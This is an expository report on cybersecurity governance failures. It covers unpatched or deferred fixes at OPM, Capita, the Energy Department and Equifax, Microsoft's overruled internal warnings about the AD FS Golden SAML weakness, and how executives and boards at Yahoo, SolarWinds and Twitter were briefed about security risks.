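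Archuleta also pointed out that the hackers were already inside when the recommendation was made. The dates partly support her. The hackers copied the background-investigation files in July and August 2014, months before the November audit, so a shutdown that winter could not have prevented that theft. But they took the personnel records in December 2014 and the fingerprint data in March 2015. It is uncertain whether a partial shutdown would have stopped those thefts, because the personnel records were in a data centre run by another department.

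Her argument also does not cover the earlier warnings. OPM learned in March 2014 that hackers had entered its network and were interested in the background-investigation system. It watched them until it expelled them in late May, but another intruder had already got in on 7 May with a contractor's login. The committee argued that basic controls, such as a second proof of identity at login, could have prevented or greatly limited the theft if OPM had introduced them when it first learned of the threat. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quoted the committee as blaming "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology".

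In April 2015, the month OPM discovered the intrusion, its chief information officer extended all authorisations that had lapsed or were due to lapse before October 2016. The agency was planning to move its systems to a new environment and saw little point in assessing the old ones first. The inspector general's office objected. An authorisation is a risk acceptance that expires so that someone has to reassess the system, but OPM extended the authorisations without reassessing the systems.

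### Capita

In March 2023, attackers stole the data of 6,656,037 people from Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services for hundreds of organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined Capita £14 million in October 2025. Capita made full admissions as part of a settlement, so the facts are less disputed than usual.

Capita did not separate its administrators' accounts into tiers. In a tiered system, the accounts that control the most important servers never log in to ordinary office computers, so an attacker who takes over an office computer cannot find a powerful password on it. The lack of tiers let the attacker gain greater privileges and move between parts of Capita's network. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), people had flagged this vulnerability at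 least three times, and Capita had not fixed it. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) dates the failure to prevent such movement from 25 May 2018, when the current data protection rules took effect, to the end of the attack almost five years later.

The attack on Capita began on 22 March 2023, when an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A security tool raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Capita's target for responding was one hour, but staff took 58 hours to quarantine the infected computer. London Loves Business's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breach* notes that some automatic action came earlier. The security operations centre was understaffed, and Capita's own evidence showed that it had consistently missed its response targets since at least September 2022.

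The attackers took most of the data on 29 and 30 March, about five days after Capita isolated the first computer. They no longer needed that computer, because the slow response had given them time to establish themselves elsewhere in the network and the untiered accounts had given them the access to do it. With proper tiers, even a 58-hour delay might have limited the attackers to one department's computers instead of several domains, although this is a judgement and not one of the regulator's findings.

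Capita had tested some systems holding millions of records only when it first brought them into use, and it did not share penetration test results beyond the business units that ordered the tests. A unit could repair its own systems, but nobody made sure that other units with the same weakness fixed theirs, and no single unit could redesign the administrator accounts for the whole group. For this reason, the ICO now advises companies to share test findings throughout the organisation.

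The regulator first proposed fines of £45 million. The final sum was about £2.10 for each person whose data the attackers stole.

### The price of a deferred fix

Investigators seldom publish the cost of a repair next to the cost of the breach it might have prevented. The US Department of Energy's inspector general came close in a December 2013 special report, *The Department of Energy's July 2013 Cyber Security Breach*. Hackers had taken personal information, including Social Security numbers, on more than 104,000 current and former employees, their relatives, and contractors. They got in through a management system that the department had connected to the internet with out-of-date software that had known flaws.

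The department had bought an upgrade for that software in March 2013 for about $4,200, but had not installed it by July. The inspector general estimated that the breach would cost the department $3.7 million in credit monitoring, other assistance and lost working time.

That ratio exaggerates how easy the choice was. The $4,200 was only the purchase price, and someone also had to test the upgrade and adapt an old application to it. If that work had brought the full cost to $100,000, the repair would still have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $3.7 million breach by at least 2.7 percentage points. At a full cost of $1 million, the reduction would have had to be at least 27 points. These calculations leave out the harm to the people whose data the hackers took, which the department did not pay for.

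The inspector general blamed a combination of technical and managerial problems, including unclear lines of responsibility, and not the upgrade alone. The upgrade was delayed between March and July because no one at the department was responsible for seeing it through. Money was not the reason, since the department had already decided that the upgrade was worth buying.

### How findings lose their owners

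These four organisations had different weaknesses, but the same administrative faults recur. A notice to everyone who might be responsible is easy to send and lets a security team record that it has passed on the warning, but each recipient has to work out whether it applies to them. Equifax's email relied on 400 people knowing what software their systems used, though the company had no complete list. If the security team had instead tried to send a ticket to the dispute portal's owner by name and found no name to put on it, the team would have learned on 9 March that the portal had no owner.

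A second gap appears when an organization accepts reports that a fix is complete without checking them. A system administrator may honestly report a patch as installed when it went onto only three of four servers, or when a server still needs a restart. Equifax's auditors criticised the honor system for this reason, and the scan of 15 March shows that an independent check can also fail if nobody tests it. A simple precaution is to run the scanner first on a machine known to have the flaw.

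Missing a deadline needs to have some consequence. Equifax's 48-hour limit passed without a reminder to the portal's team, and Capita missed its one-hour target for months before the attack. After enough missed deadlines, staff learn which ones they can ignore. Without punishing anyone, an organization could automatically send overdue findings to the owner's superior, or give the security team the right to disconnect the system. But disconnection is hard to carry out, as OPM's refusal shows, and the threat has little effect if managers know nobody will act on it.

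A decision to accept a risk can become a permanent exemption. A manager may reasonably leave a flaw unfixed for six months because a replacement system is coming. If the replacement is late, that reason no longer holds, but the exemption continues unless someone has to renew it. Meanwhile, the manager may leave, attackers may find an easier way to use the flaw, or the system may come to hold more sensitive data. OPM's planned move to new systems was this kind of reason. Microsoft's delay in retiring its old signing key followed a similar pattern, although the public record does not show that anyone formally accepted the risk.

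These weaknesses could have stayed open even if everyone followed procedure and nobody decided they were unimportant. Equifax's security team sent a notice, but its recipients could assume it was meant for someone else. Capita's testers reported to the unit that had hired them.

### Choosing among thousands of findings

Large organisations always find more weaknesses than they can fix, so any breach through a known weakness will look negligent afterwards. A list of 8,500 vulnerabilities is not unusual for a big company. If an engineer spends a week on a harmless flaw, work on the dangerous ones is delayed.

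Research on exploited flaws partly supports this reply. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, Jacobs, Romanosky, Adjerid and colleagues (2020) studied about 76,000 published vulnerabilities and found evidence that attackers had used roughly 5% of them. They described a trade-off between coverage, the share of dangerous flaws that a company fixes, and efficiency, the share of its fixes that were needed. A company that patches everything has perfect coverage, but most of its fixes are unnecessary.

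At a 5% rate, a backlog of 8,500 flaws, the size of Equifax's, would contain about 425 dangerous ones. A company that could repair only 850 flaws and picked them at random would expect to fix about 43 of the dangerous ones and leave 382. If a better ranking put half of the dangerous flaws among the first 850, the same amount of work would fix more than 200. A company with too few staff to fix everything therefore depends heavily on how well it ranks its flaws.

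In Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breach affecting over 6 million people*, Mark Young, a partner at the law firm Covington, said the ICO had recognised that a company of Capita's size might not be able to run penetration tests on every system. Which systems it had to test depended on the volume and sensitivity of the data. On that reading, Capita was at fault for prioritising poorly, not for being unable to test everything.

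The reply is a weak defense of Equifax. Its security team had given the Struts flaw the top ranking and the shortest deadline in the policy. Equifax tried to fix the flaw, rather than putting it off for more urgent repairs, but did not notice that it had failed. Its two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, faced the same disclosure. The Senate subcommittee found that TransUnion began patching its vulnerable copies of Struts within days, and that Experian took an affected server offline and began to patch it. Both companies kept inventories of their systems and used software to verify that patches had been installed. The comparison covers only three firms, and attackers may not have tried equally hard against each, but it shows that a company of this type could find and patch the flaw in 2017.

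Cost is not much of a defence either. If each of the 8,500 items in Equifax's backlog had cost $4,200 to fix, as the Energy Department's upgrade did, clearing the list would have cost about $36 million. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities, so clearing the list would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a settlement by about six percentage points. This is a rough estimate, because repairs to old systems can cost far more than $4,200. But Equifax would not have needed to clear the whole list to patch one portal.

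The reply is stronger for Capita, because reorganising administrators' accounts across a large group takes months and can lock staff out of systems they need. A sensible company might have put it off for a year, but it would then have had reason to compensate elsewhere, for instance by staffing the team that had to catch an intruder quickly. Capita left the accounts unfixed while that team was understaffed.

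OPM's case comes closest to a real choice among bad options. Archuleta knew what the inspector general had recommended, weighed it against the need to keep pensions and background checks running, and took responsibility for the decision. Shutting everything down was probably unrealistic. But the agency could have put tighter controls on its most sensitive systems, such as requiring smart-card logins for everyone with access to the background-check files, which the auditors had also been asking for.

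## Concerns that were heard and overruled

Andrew Harris, a security engineer at Microsoft, found that intruders could pose as any employee of an organisation that used a common Microsoft login product. He said he pressed the company for several years to address the problem. He got his answers in calls and meetings, whereas OPM's inspector general got a written reply. By Harris's account, managers agreed that the problem was serious but declined to act quickly. He left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of a Russian hacking campaign that had used the same weakness against US government agencies.

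ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published Harris's story in June 2024. It is a former employee's allegation, and he now works for CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. But other people support parts of it. His former boss, Nick DiCola, confirmed sending him to the team that handles such reports, and an official at the New York Police Department confirmed getting his warning. Three former colleagues, who asked not to be named, remembered his complaints. They had heard about the most important meeting from Harris, so they can confirm that he told the same story then, but not what the managers said. Microsoft did not dispute the findings and declined to make the managers available for interviews.

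### The weakness in the login system

Many organisations use single sign-on, which lets employees log in once and then open everything they need. In the product Harris studied, Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a server on the organisation's own premises checks who the employee is and issues a digital pass, or token, signed with a secret key. When the employee opens a cloud service, such as email hosted in a Microsoft data centre, the service checks the signature and lets them in. The tokens follow a common industry format called SAML.

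The cloud service relies entirely on that signature, so anyone who steals the key can make a token for any employee, including the most powerful administrators. ProPublica compared this to a burglar who climbs through one open window, finds the landlord's master key and copies it. The theft is hard to notice because the original key stays in place and the forged logins look like ordinary ones in the records. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that a forged token also gets past multi-factor authentication, an extra check such as a code sent by text message.

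An intruder needs deep access to the organisation's own servers before they can steal the key, so Microsoft's reviewers thought the real security failure had happened earlier. Harris was concerned that a break-in at one badly defended office could spread to the cloud, which Microsoft was selling as the safest place for important data. Customers who used AD FS to reach another company's cloud, such as Amazon's, were exposed too.

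### The answers Harris got

Harris began his research in 2016, after intruders reached the cloud data of a large American technology company and left almost no trace. It took him months to find the weakness. DiCola sent him to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of weaknesses in Microsoft's products and decides which need fixing. Its staff declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to get into a customer's own server. They said this was the "security boundary" and did not count the later move from the server to the cloud.

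Harris then went outside the chain of command to the team that managed Microsoft's login products. He accepted that a permanent fix would take time, so he proposed that Microsoft tell customers in the meantime to turn off a feature called seamless single sign-on. Customers' employees would then have to log in a second time to reach the cloud. Harris recalled that everyone "violently agreed" with him about the size of the problem and "violently disagreed" about fixing it quickly.

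Harris said a product manager called the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one" and gave him several reasons for it. A public warning would alert attackers. The change would cause trouble for the federal government, whose employees logged in with smart cards, and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. It would also give up an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to log in twice. A product that could replace AD FS was "on the road map", but it was unclear when customers would get it.

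In November 2017 the security company CyberArk publicly described the weakness, which it named Golden SAML, and published a demonstration that attackers could learn from. Harris thought this made the matter urgent, so he went back to both teams. The response centre repeated its view of the boundary, and the product manager stood by the earlier decision. Harris then appealed to more senior managers, including Bharat Shah, the vice-president for Azure cloud security, who also oversaw the response centre. They told him to take the problem back to the response centre.

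He did so again in 2018 with the discovery about multi-factor authentication, calling it "a nonstarter". In March 2019 two researchers from Mandiant, the company that investigated the Equifax breach, showed a conference in Germany how intruders could reach an organisation's cloud accounts through AD FS. Mandiant said it had told Microsoft beforehand.

Meanwhile, Harris was warning customers himself. He told the New York Police Department, which turned the feature off, and he posted a discreet offer of help on LinkedIn. At his exit interview, he raised the weakness with Shah one last time. Harris said Shah listened but offered no feedback.

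### The weakness in the SolarWinds campaign

The campaign takes its name from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the code, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), but the government had by then identified only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies affected by the campaign. The code let the hackers into an organisation's network, and in some cases they then used forged tokens to get into its cloud email and files. ProPublica found that they stole data this way from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the National Institutes of Health.

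Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at the hearing in February 2021. Senator Marco Rubio asked when the company had learned of the weakness and what it had done since. Smith replied that the hackers had used it in only 15% of cases, and only after they had extensive access to the network. He pointed out that SAML was an industry standard in many companies' products and said that Microsoft had long been moving customers to a newer one. He then listed five precautions and said that an organisation that took all five would in all likelihood have suffered "almost no damage".

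Most of this answer concerned what customers could have done. Some of the advice was good, such as moving logins to the cloud, which removes the need for the server that holds the key. Multi-factor authentication, another of the five, might have kept intruders out at the start, but it would not have stopped a forged token. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, was more critical of Microsoft. CRN's *10 Boldest Statements From The SolarWinds Senate Hearing* reports that he described how the hackers had exploited limitations in the design of Microsoft's authentication. CrowdStrike competed with Microsoft and by then employed Harris.

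The 15% figure referred to the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, so it meant about nine organisations. Smith acknowledged that there were certainly other victims. A count of cases is also a poor guide to the harm. Senator Ron Wyden's staff replied that one of those victims was the US Treasury, which lost emails from dozens of officials (Reuters, 2021).

But the figure does limit what Harris's proposal could have achieved. In most of the known cases the hackers did not use forged tokens, so turning off the feature would have made no difference. In the others, customers would have had to follow Microsoft's advice, and organisations don't always manage that. Equifax, for example, failed to install a free patch.

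Smith also told the Senate in writing that Microsoft's security professionals learned of the weakness "at precisely the same time" as everyone else, when CyberArk published its paper. If Harris is right, some of them had already heard about it from him. CyberArk's researchers say they had also raised it with people at Microsoft before publishing.

Smith appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee a few hours after ProPublica published its story. *TRANSCRIPT* (Miller, 2024) records Representative Seth Magaziner asking him whether his testimony about 2017 had been incorrect. Smith said he had been at the White House that morning and had not had a chance to read the article. In a follow-up, ProPublica said it had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier.

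### Were the reasons good ones?

Microsoft defends its assessment by saying it "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". There is some evidence of that consensus, so a reviewer who gave the weakness a low rating in 2017 was not unusual. Before publishing, CyberArk described the weakness in a private chat group of about ten security researchers from various companies, and the others were dismissive. One of CyberArk's researchers recalled people asking what the big deal was. Smith told the Senate that neither the intelligence agencies nor the rest of the government had treated the weakness as a priority.

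An industry consensus could support the response centre's technical rating, but it is less relevant to the product team's refusal. Harris says the team agreed with him about the danger but had other reasons for refusing.

The security boundary was a technical reason for refusing Harris's report, and the principle behind it is fair. Former employees said the response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and never had enough staff. It needed a rule for setting some aside, and it was sensible to set aside attacks that only work if the attacker already controls the server. But "security boundary" had no formal definition when Harris first reported the weakness. Former staff told ProPublica that the centre routinely used the term to turn reports away, and outside researchers printed T-shirts making fun of it. Vagueness does not fully explain the refusal, because the centre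 had published a definition by the time Harris returned in 2018, and his report still fell outside it.

The company's more serious mistake was to use its rule about which defects to patch to decide what customers needed to know. Customers may need to know about a weakness even if the company hasn't promised to patch it. An organisation deciding whether to move its most sensitive files to the cloud would want to know that they would be only as safe there as the server in its own office.

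The worry about helping attackers was also a respectable security judgement, since companies often keep quiet about a flaw until they have a fix. But this reason became much weaker in November 2017, when CyberArk published the details, and Microsoft still didn't change its decision. Either secrecy had never been the main reason, or nobody reconsidered the decision after the details became public. Harris also thought that Microsoft could have recommended the change without explaining the attack. That might have worked for a few important customers, as it did with the New York police, but a message to every AD FS customer would probably have led attackers to look for the reason.

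The objection about smart cards was partly technical. Federal rules required employees to use the cards, which generated a random password at each login. Turning the feature off would have stopped the cards from working for cloud services, so employees would have needed another, possibly less secure, way to log in. A careful engineer might have rejected Harris's proposal for federal agencies for that reason alone. But the objection did not justify withholding the advice from customers without smart cards, or keeping the agencies from making the choice themselves.

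The Pentagon contract and the rivalry with Okta were commercial reasons. The only direct evidence that the manager gave them is Harris's account, although DiCola also told ProPublica that the race to win new markets drove the product teams' decisions. After the SolarWinds campaign came to light, Microsoft advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on in AD FS, so it evidently considered the inconvenience acceptable, at least once customers knew about the danger.

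The planned replacement was an engineering matter, but it also gave Microsoft a reason to delay, as OPM's planned move to new systems had done for OPM. Microsoft began offering the replacement in 2022, about five years after the product manager mentioned it. Dustin Childs, who had worked at the response centre, said its staff often told researchers to expect a fix in the next version of a product, which could be years away.

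Both teams acted within their authority, since the response centre decided what counted as a vulnerability and the product team decided what to do with its product. Every software company weighs security against cost and convenience, and its engineers will lose some of those arguments. But here the team that would bear the commercial cost of a fix was also judging the risk of going without one. Former employees said pay and promotion in product teams depended on releasing new features. The customers, who bore most of the risk, could not object because they did not know about it.

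No known record shows a named executive accepting the risk and setting a date to review it. With such a record, CyberArk's paper and Mandiant's demonstration would have been obvious occasions to reopen the question. Harris complained that Microsoft had no equivalent of an inspector general. OPM refused its inspector general's most drastic recommendation, but the inspector general's audits later let Congress establish what the agency's leaders had known. Evidence of what Microsoft's leaders knew about AD FS still comes largely from Harris's recollection.

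### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report covered the previous year's Exchange intrusion, not Harris's case, so it is separate evidence on whether he had run into one bad decision or a habit. As in Harris's case, the Exchange intruders forged login tokens, but they used a key that belonged to Microsoft rather than to a single customer. Combined with another flaw, that key could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

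The Board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The history of the stolen key is the closest parallel to the AD FS decision. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft replaced its consumer account keys infrequently and by hand. After this manual process led to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had not yet extended its automatic process for business accounts to consumer accounts, and it had no alert to tell staff when a key was getting old. Stopping protected customers from another outage, which they would have noticed at once, but created a security risk that stayed invisible until someone stole a key.

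The Board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so Microsoft could not blame the Exchange intrusion on following standard industry practice. Google, for example, had rebuilt its login system after a 2009 attack that investigators linked to the same group.

Other reasons concerned what Microsoft failed to notice or correct. In 2021 it had let an employee of a newly acquired company connect to its network without detecting that hackers already controlled the employee's laptop. Microsoft had also told the Board that the errors in its post about the cause of the Exchange intrusion were "not material". The Board disagreed. Microsoft had investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key and still did not know, and customers who thought it had found the cause could not properly judge whether they were still at risk.

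The Board concluded that the pattern of failings reflected a culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management, though it accepted that any one of them might be understandable. At the House hearing, Smith said it was probably a mistake to have a company's competitors on a board reviewing it. Magaziner replied that those members had recused themselves from the findings, the final report and the recommendations.

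The Board made 25 recommendations, 16 of which applied to Microsoft. It said Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and hold leaders at all levels accountable for carrying it out. It also said the company should consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements, and that cloud providers should stop charging extra for security logs like the one the State Department had used to find the intruders.

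### What Microsoft has changed

In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised and promised to act on all 16 recommendations. Microsoft had already started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. By June 2024 it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work.

Nadella told employees to put security first, the kind of trade-off on which Harris had been overruled, and said this would sometimes mean delaying new features or ending support for old systems. But Bill Gates had given Microsoft almost the same instruction in a 2002 memo, and the Board concluded that the company had since drifted from it. Former staff told ProPublica that product teams responded to Gates's memo at first, but that the response centre's influence later faded.

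Changes to pay may last longer. Since July 2024, cybersecurity alone has determined a third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus for Microsoft's 16 most senior people. In Miller's transcript, Smith gave a rough estimate that the individual part made up 15% or 20% of their cash pay. On that estimate, between 5% and 7% of their cash pay would depend on security, and a much smaller share of their total pay, which includes stock. Magaziner pointed out that a company would find it hard to take back a cash bonus if a security failure emerged years later. This would have mattered in the AD FS case, where about three years passed between the product team's refusal and the discovery of the attack.

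Other employees now discuss security in their twice-yearly reviews with their managers. Smith said these reviews affect bonuses, though not by a set formula. Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*, describing the company's April 2025 progress report, confirmed that every employee had a security priority tied to reviews. This change reaches the product managers, whose incentives former employees had criticised most.

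Microsoft has been less clear about where an engineer like Harris should go. Bennie Thompson, the House committee's senior Democrat, asked Smith to commit to a process or an ombudsman for employees' security concerns. Smith pointed to the new deputy CISOs, senior security officers whom Microsoft had placed throughout the company. They give an engineer someone to talk to outside the product team, but Harris had found plenty of people to talk to. He needed someone who could overrule the product team, and Smith did not say whether a deputy CISO could.

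Microsoft did what the Board asked on security logs. Smith told the committee that the company would keep them for six months and provide them to business customers at no extra cost, and said he wished it had moved faster.

Microsoft was slower to hold back new features. In May 2024, the month it expanded its security programme, it announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen. Security experts objected, and Microsoft changed the feature before releasing it. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* criticised Microsoft for not halting development of its main software platforms, as it had after Gates's memo. The Board had asked the company only to consider a step of this kind.

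Microsoft had published four progress reports by July 2026. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that had reached their target, three that were close and twelve with significant progress. According to *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of that report, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication covered 99.97% of combinations of users and devices, and the company had retired 1.4 million unused apps.

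These are the company's own figures. The Board had also recommended that CISA check each year which security practices the major cloud providers had adopted and publish the results, naming any provider that refused to answer.

The announcement also mentions a central risk register, which could supply the record missing in the AD FS case if it lists who accepted each risk and when they must review it. The published figures mostly count technical controls. They do not show how often product teams still overrule security staff, or whether any executive has lost part of a bonus for missing a security target.

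## What executives and boards were told

Andrew Harris could argue his case to a Microsoft vice-president, but most warnings reach the top of a company as a line in someone else's summary. An engineer describes a weakness to a manager, the manager mentions it in a quarterly report, and an executive condenses several such reports into a few slides for the directors. Boards need these summaries because they can't read thousands of findings, but the summaries can obscure how large or urgent a problem is, even if nobody lies.

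Three companies illustrate the problem, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. Yahoo's board published findings against the company's executives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and later dropped the case. The claims about Twitter's board come mainly from a security chief the company had fired.

### Yahoo

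In late 2014 hackers copied information on about 500 million Yahoo accounts, including names, phone numbers, dates of birth and scrambled passwords. Yahoo announced the theft on 22 September 2016, two months after it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon. In November it admitted that some employees had known in 2014 that a state-sponsored hacker was in the network (Hackett, 2016, *Yahoo Knew About the Breach in 2014*). An independent board committee was already investigating.

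Yahoo's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in March 2017, gives the committee's conclusions. By December 2014 the security team understood that the attacker had taken copies of user database backup files. Senior executives and some of the legal staff knew that a state-sponsored hacker had used an internal account management tool to get into certain accounts. The company notified 26 users the hacker had specifically targeted, consulted law enforcement and strengthened its security, which was a reasonable response to spying on a few people but not to the theft of a database.

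The committee found that certain executives "did not properly comprehend or investigate" what the security team knew. It could not establish how much anyone outside the team had heard about the copied files or understood their significance. The legal team had enough information in 2014 to justify substantial further inquiry but did not pursue it. As a result, the company got inadequate advice about its legal and business risks, and neither the full board nor its audit committee learned how serious the incident was. The committee did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed information.

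The SEC later put more of the responsibility on the people who received the warning. In April 2018 it fined Yahoo's successor company, Altaba, $35 million. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach* (2018), the SEC found that the security team identified the breach within days and immediately reported it to members of senior management and the legal team. The two accounts are compatible if the executives heard that hackers had got in but did not understand that they had stolen the database.

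Both accounts are open to question. Altaba settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. An outside law firm and a forensic expert helped the board's committee, but the company faced about 43 proposed class actions from users, as well as shareholder lawsuits, and a finding of deliberate concealment would have made these cases harder to defend. The failures that the committee did admit are more convincing because admitting them could also have hurt the company's defense.

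The board withheld the 2016 cash bonus of the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and accepted her offer to give up her 2017 share award. The general counsel, Ronald Bell, resigned without severance pay. Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million, or about 7%, and Yahoo agreed to bear half of certain later costs from the breaches. The 2014 warning does not account for the whole price cut, because Yahoo had by then also disclosed a separate theft from 2013 that affected more than a billion accounts. Yahoo learned of that theft from files that law enforcement supplied in November 2016.

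### SolarWinds

In 2020, the Russian hackers hid their code in Orion, a SolarWinds product. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) accused SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about the company's defences. Much of the case relied on internal messages, which show how staff described the same kinds of problems to different readers.

In June 2018 a network engineer reported a gap in SolarWinds' virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees connect remotely. Anyone with a valid login could connect from a device the company did not manage, avoiding the software meant to catch people copying data. The engineer proposed giving full access only to recognised devices. After meeting resistance, he sent a more urgent message in August and gave a presentation to managers, warning of "major reputation and financial loss". One of the managers sent the slides to Brown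 on 31 August. The SEC alleged that Brown took the matter no further. In January 2020 the same manager sent him the slides again, noting that the recommendation "did not get any traction" the first time.

By then, according to the SEC, the hackers had been using the VPN for a year. They had connected in January 2019 with stolen login details and an unmanaged device, although the SEC accepted that they might have got in earlier by another route.

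SolarWinds' executives were hearing about access problems in the meantime, but in more general language.

| Date | Who told whom | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The engineer, to managers | An intruder could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late" |
| August 2019 | Brown, in a review that the chief executive received | "Access and privilege to critical systems/data is inappropriate" |
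| March 2020 | A quarterly risk review, for senior technology executives who briefed the chief executive | "Significant deficiencies in user access management" |
| October 2018 to November 2020 | The company, to investors | "We may be unable to anticipate these techniques" |

These documents were written separately, but only the engineer described how an intruder could get in and what they could do afterwards. An executive who reads about "deficiencies in user access management" can't tell whether former employees keep their logins a week too long or whether a stranger can move around the network unseen.

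If the SEC's quotations are representative, executives knew that security was weak but may not have known which weakness could be disastrous. According to the complaint, the chief information officer told the chief executive in 2019 that the shortage of staff to respond to incidents was a "key risk", and the August 2019 review offered little reassurance.

### What remains of the SolarWinds case

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024. He ruled that SolarWinds had adequately warned investors about the risk of cyberattacks, that the SEC's criticism of the company's first announcement of the breach relied on hindsight, and that a law on internal accounting controls did not extend to cybersecurity. He let one fraud claim continue, over a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described strong passwords and tightly limited access. At that stage a judge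 assumes that the alleged facts are true, so he had not tested the SEC's evidence for that claim.

In April 2025, SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the SEC now admitted the company "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). The SEC opposed the motion in June, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025). In July, before the judge had ruled, the two sides announced a settlement in principle, but they never finalised it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025).

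The SEC instead dropped the case on 20 November 2025. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the agency cannot bring the same claims again, and neither side pays the other's costs. The agreement contains no findings or admissions. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributed the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and said it did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

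So no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled anyone. The messages are good evidence of what some employees thought, but the SEC chose which ones to quote. The SEC's account is firmer on one point, because Brown confirmed under oath that in 2020 the company had built one component of Orion outside its secure development process.

The company's argument about routine practice may also be compatible with its staff's complaints. A manager can truthfully report that the company usually follows its password policy even when an engineer has found a server that doesn't. In November 2019 an outside researcher told SolarWinds that the password for a server that distributed its software updates, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. An intruder needs only one exception like this, which a summary of normal practice would leave out.

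### Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and The Washington Post and CNN published it in August.

Zatko alleged that senior executives had told him to give the board his first assessment of the company's security orally instead of in a detailed written report. He also said they had ordered him to present selected data that gave a false impression of progress, and had a consulting firm's report altered without his knowledge. His most specific complaint was that a December 2021 presentation to the board's risk committee had been misleading. He told the company this in early January, and the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him about two weeks later.

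Twitter said it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies. A person familiar with his time there told The Washington Post the company had investigated his security claims and found them sensationalist and without merit.

Zatko repeated his allegations under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022, saying that Twitter's leaders were misleading "even its own board of directors". Agrawal declined to appear. The committee did not examine the board papers and rule on them. Elon Musk cited the allegations when he tried to withdraw from buying Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October, before the trial, so the court never tested them either.

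Zatko's broader description of weak security has better support. In 2020, after hackers took over the accounts of politicians and celebrities, New York's financial regulator criticised Twitter's controls and found that the company had no CISO at the time. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, in a case that involved looking up users' private data. These findings make it more plausible that too many employees had too much access, but they don't show what executives told the directors, which remains Zatko's word against the company's.

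### Scores that hide the worst weakness

If Zatko is right about the December presentation, an accurate number can mislead a board as much as a false one. One slide told directors that 92% of employees' computers had security software. According to Zatko, that software was reporting that about a third of those computers were insecure, so only around 60% of all employees' computers were both covered and secure. Another slide attributed 7% of security incidents to excessive access to internal systems, while Zatko put the figure at 60%.

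An average can hide a dangerous weakness even when no one has cherry-picked the data. Suppose a company scores 20 security controls from 0 to 5. Nineteen score 4, and the one that protects remote access scores 0, so the average is 3.8. If two of the nineteen scored 3 in the previous quarter and the rest were unchanged, the average was 3.7. The directors see an improvement, but an intruder can still get in through remote access.

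The labels on a scorecard also affect what readers conclude from it. In September 2019 SolarWinds assessed itself against 325 government security controls, according to the SEC. It had a practice in place for 21 and nothing in place for 198. It said the other 106 "may be in place" but needed a detailed review. Someone summarising this could report that the company met 6% of the controls or, by counting every uncertain one, 39%. A later assessment rated 40% as "met or partially met", which groups finished controls with barely started ones. The SEC also quoted Brown telling colleagues that, for a prospective customer, he had described partly mitigated problems as mitigated.

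Risk acceptances can be just as vague. In September 2020 an engineering manager asked Brown and others to accept "the risk of legacy issues in the Orion Platform", because new security problems were arriving faster than engineers could fix them. The form rightly named the people who would accept the risk. But "legacy issues" could mean anything from an untidy settings page to a flaw that let attackers run their own code, so a signature on such a form shows little more than that executives knew there was a backlog.

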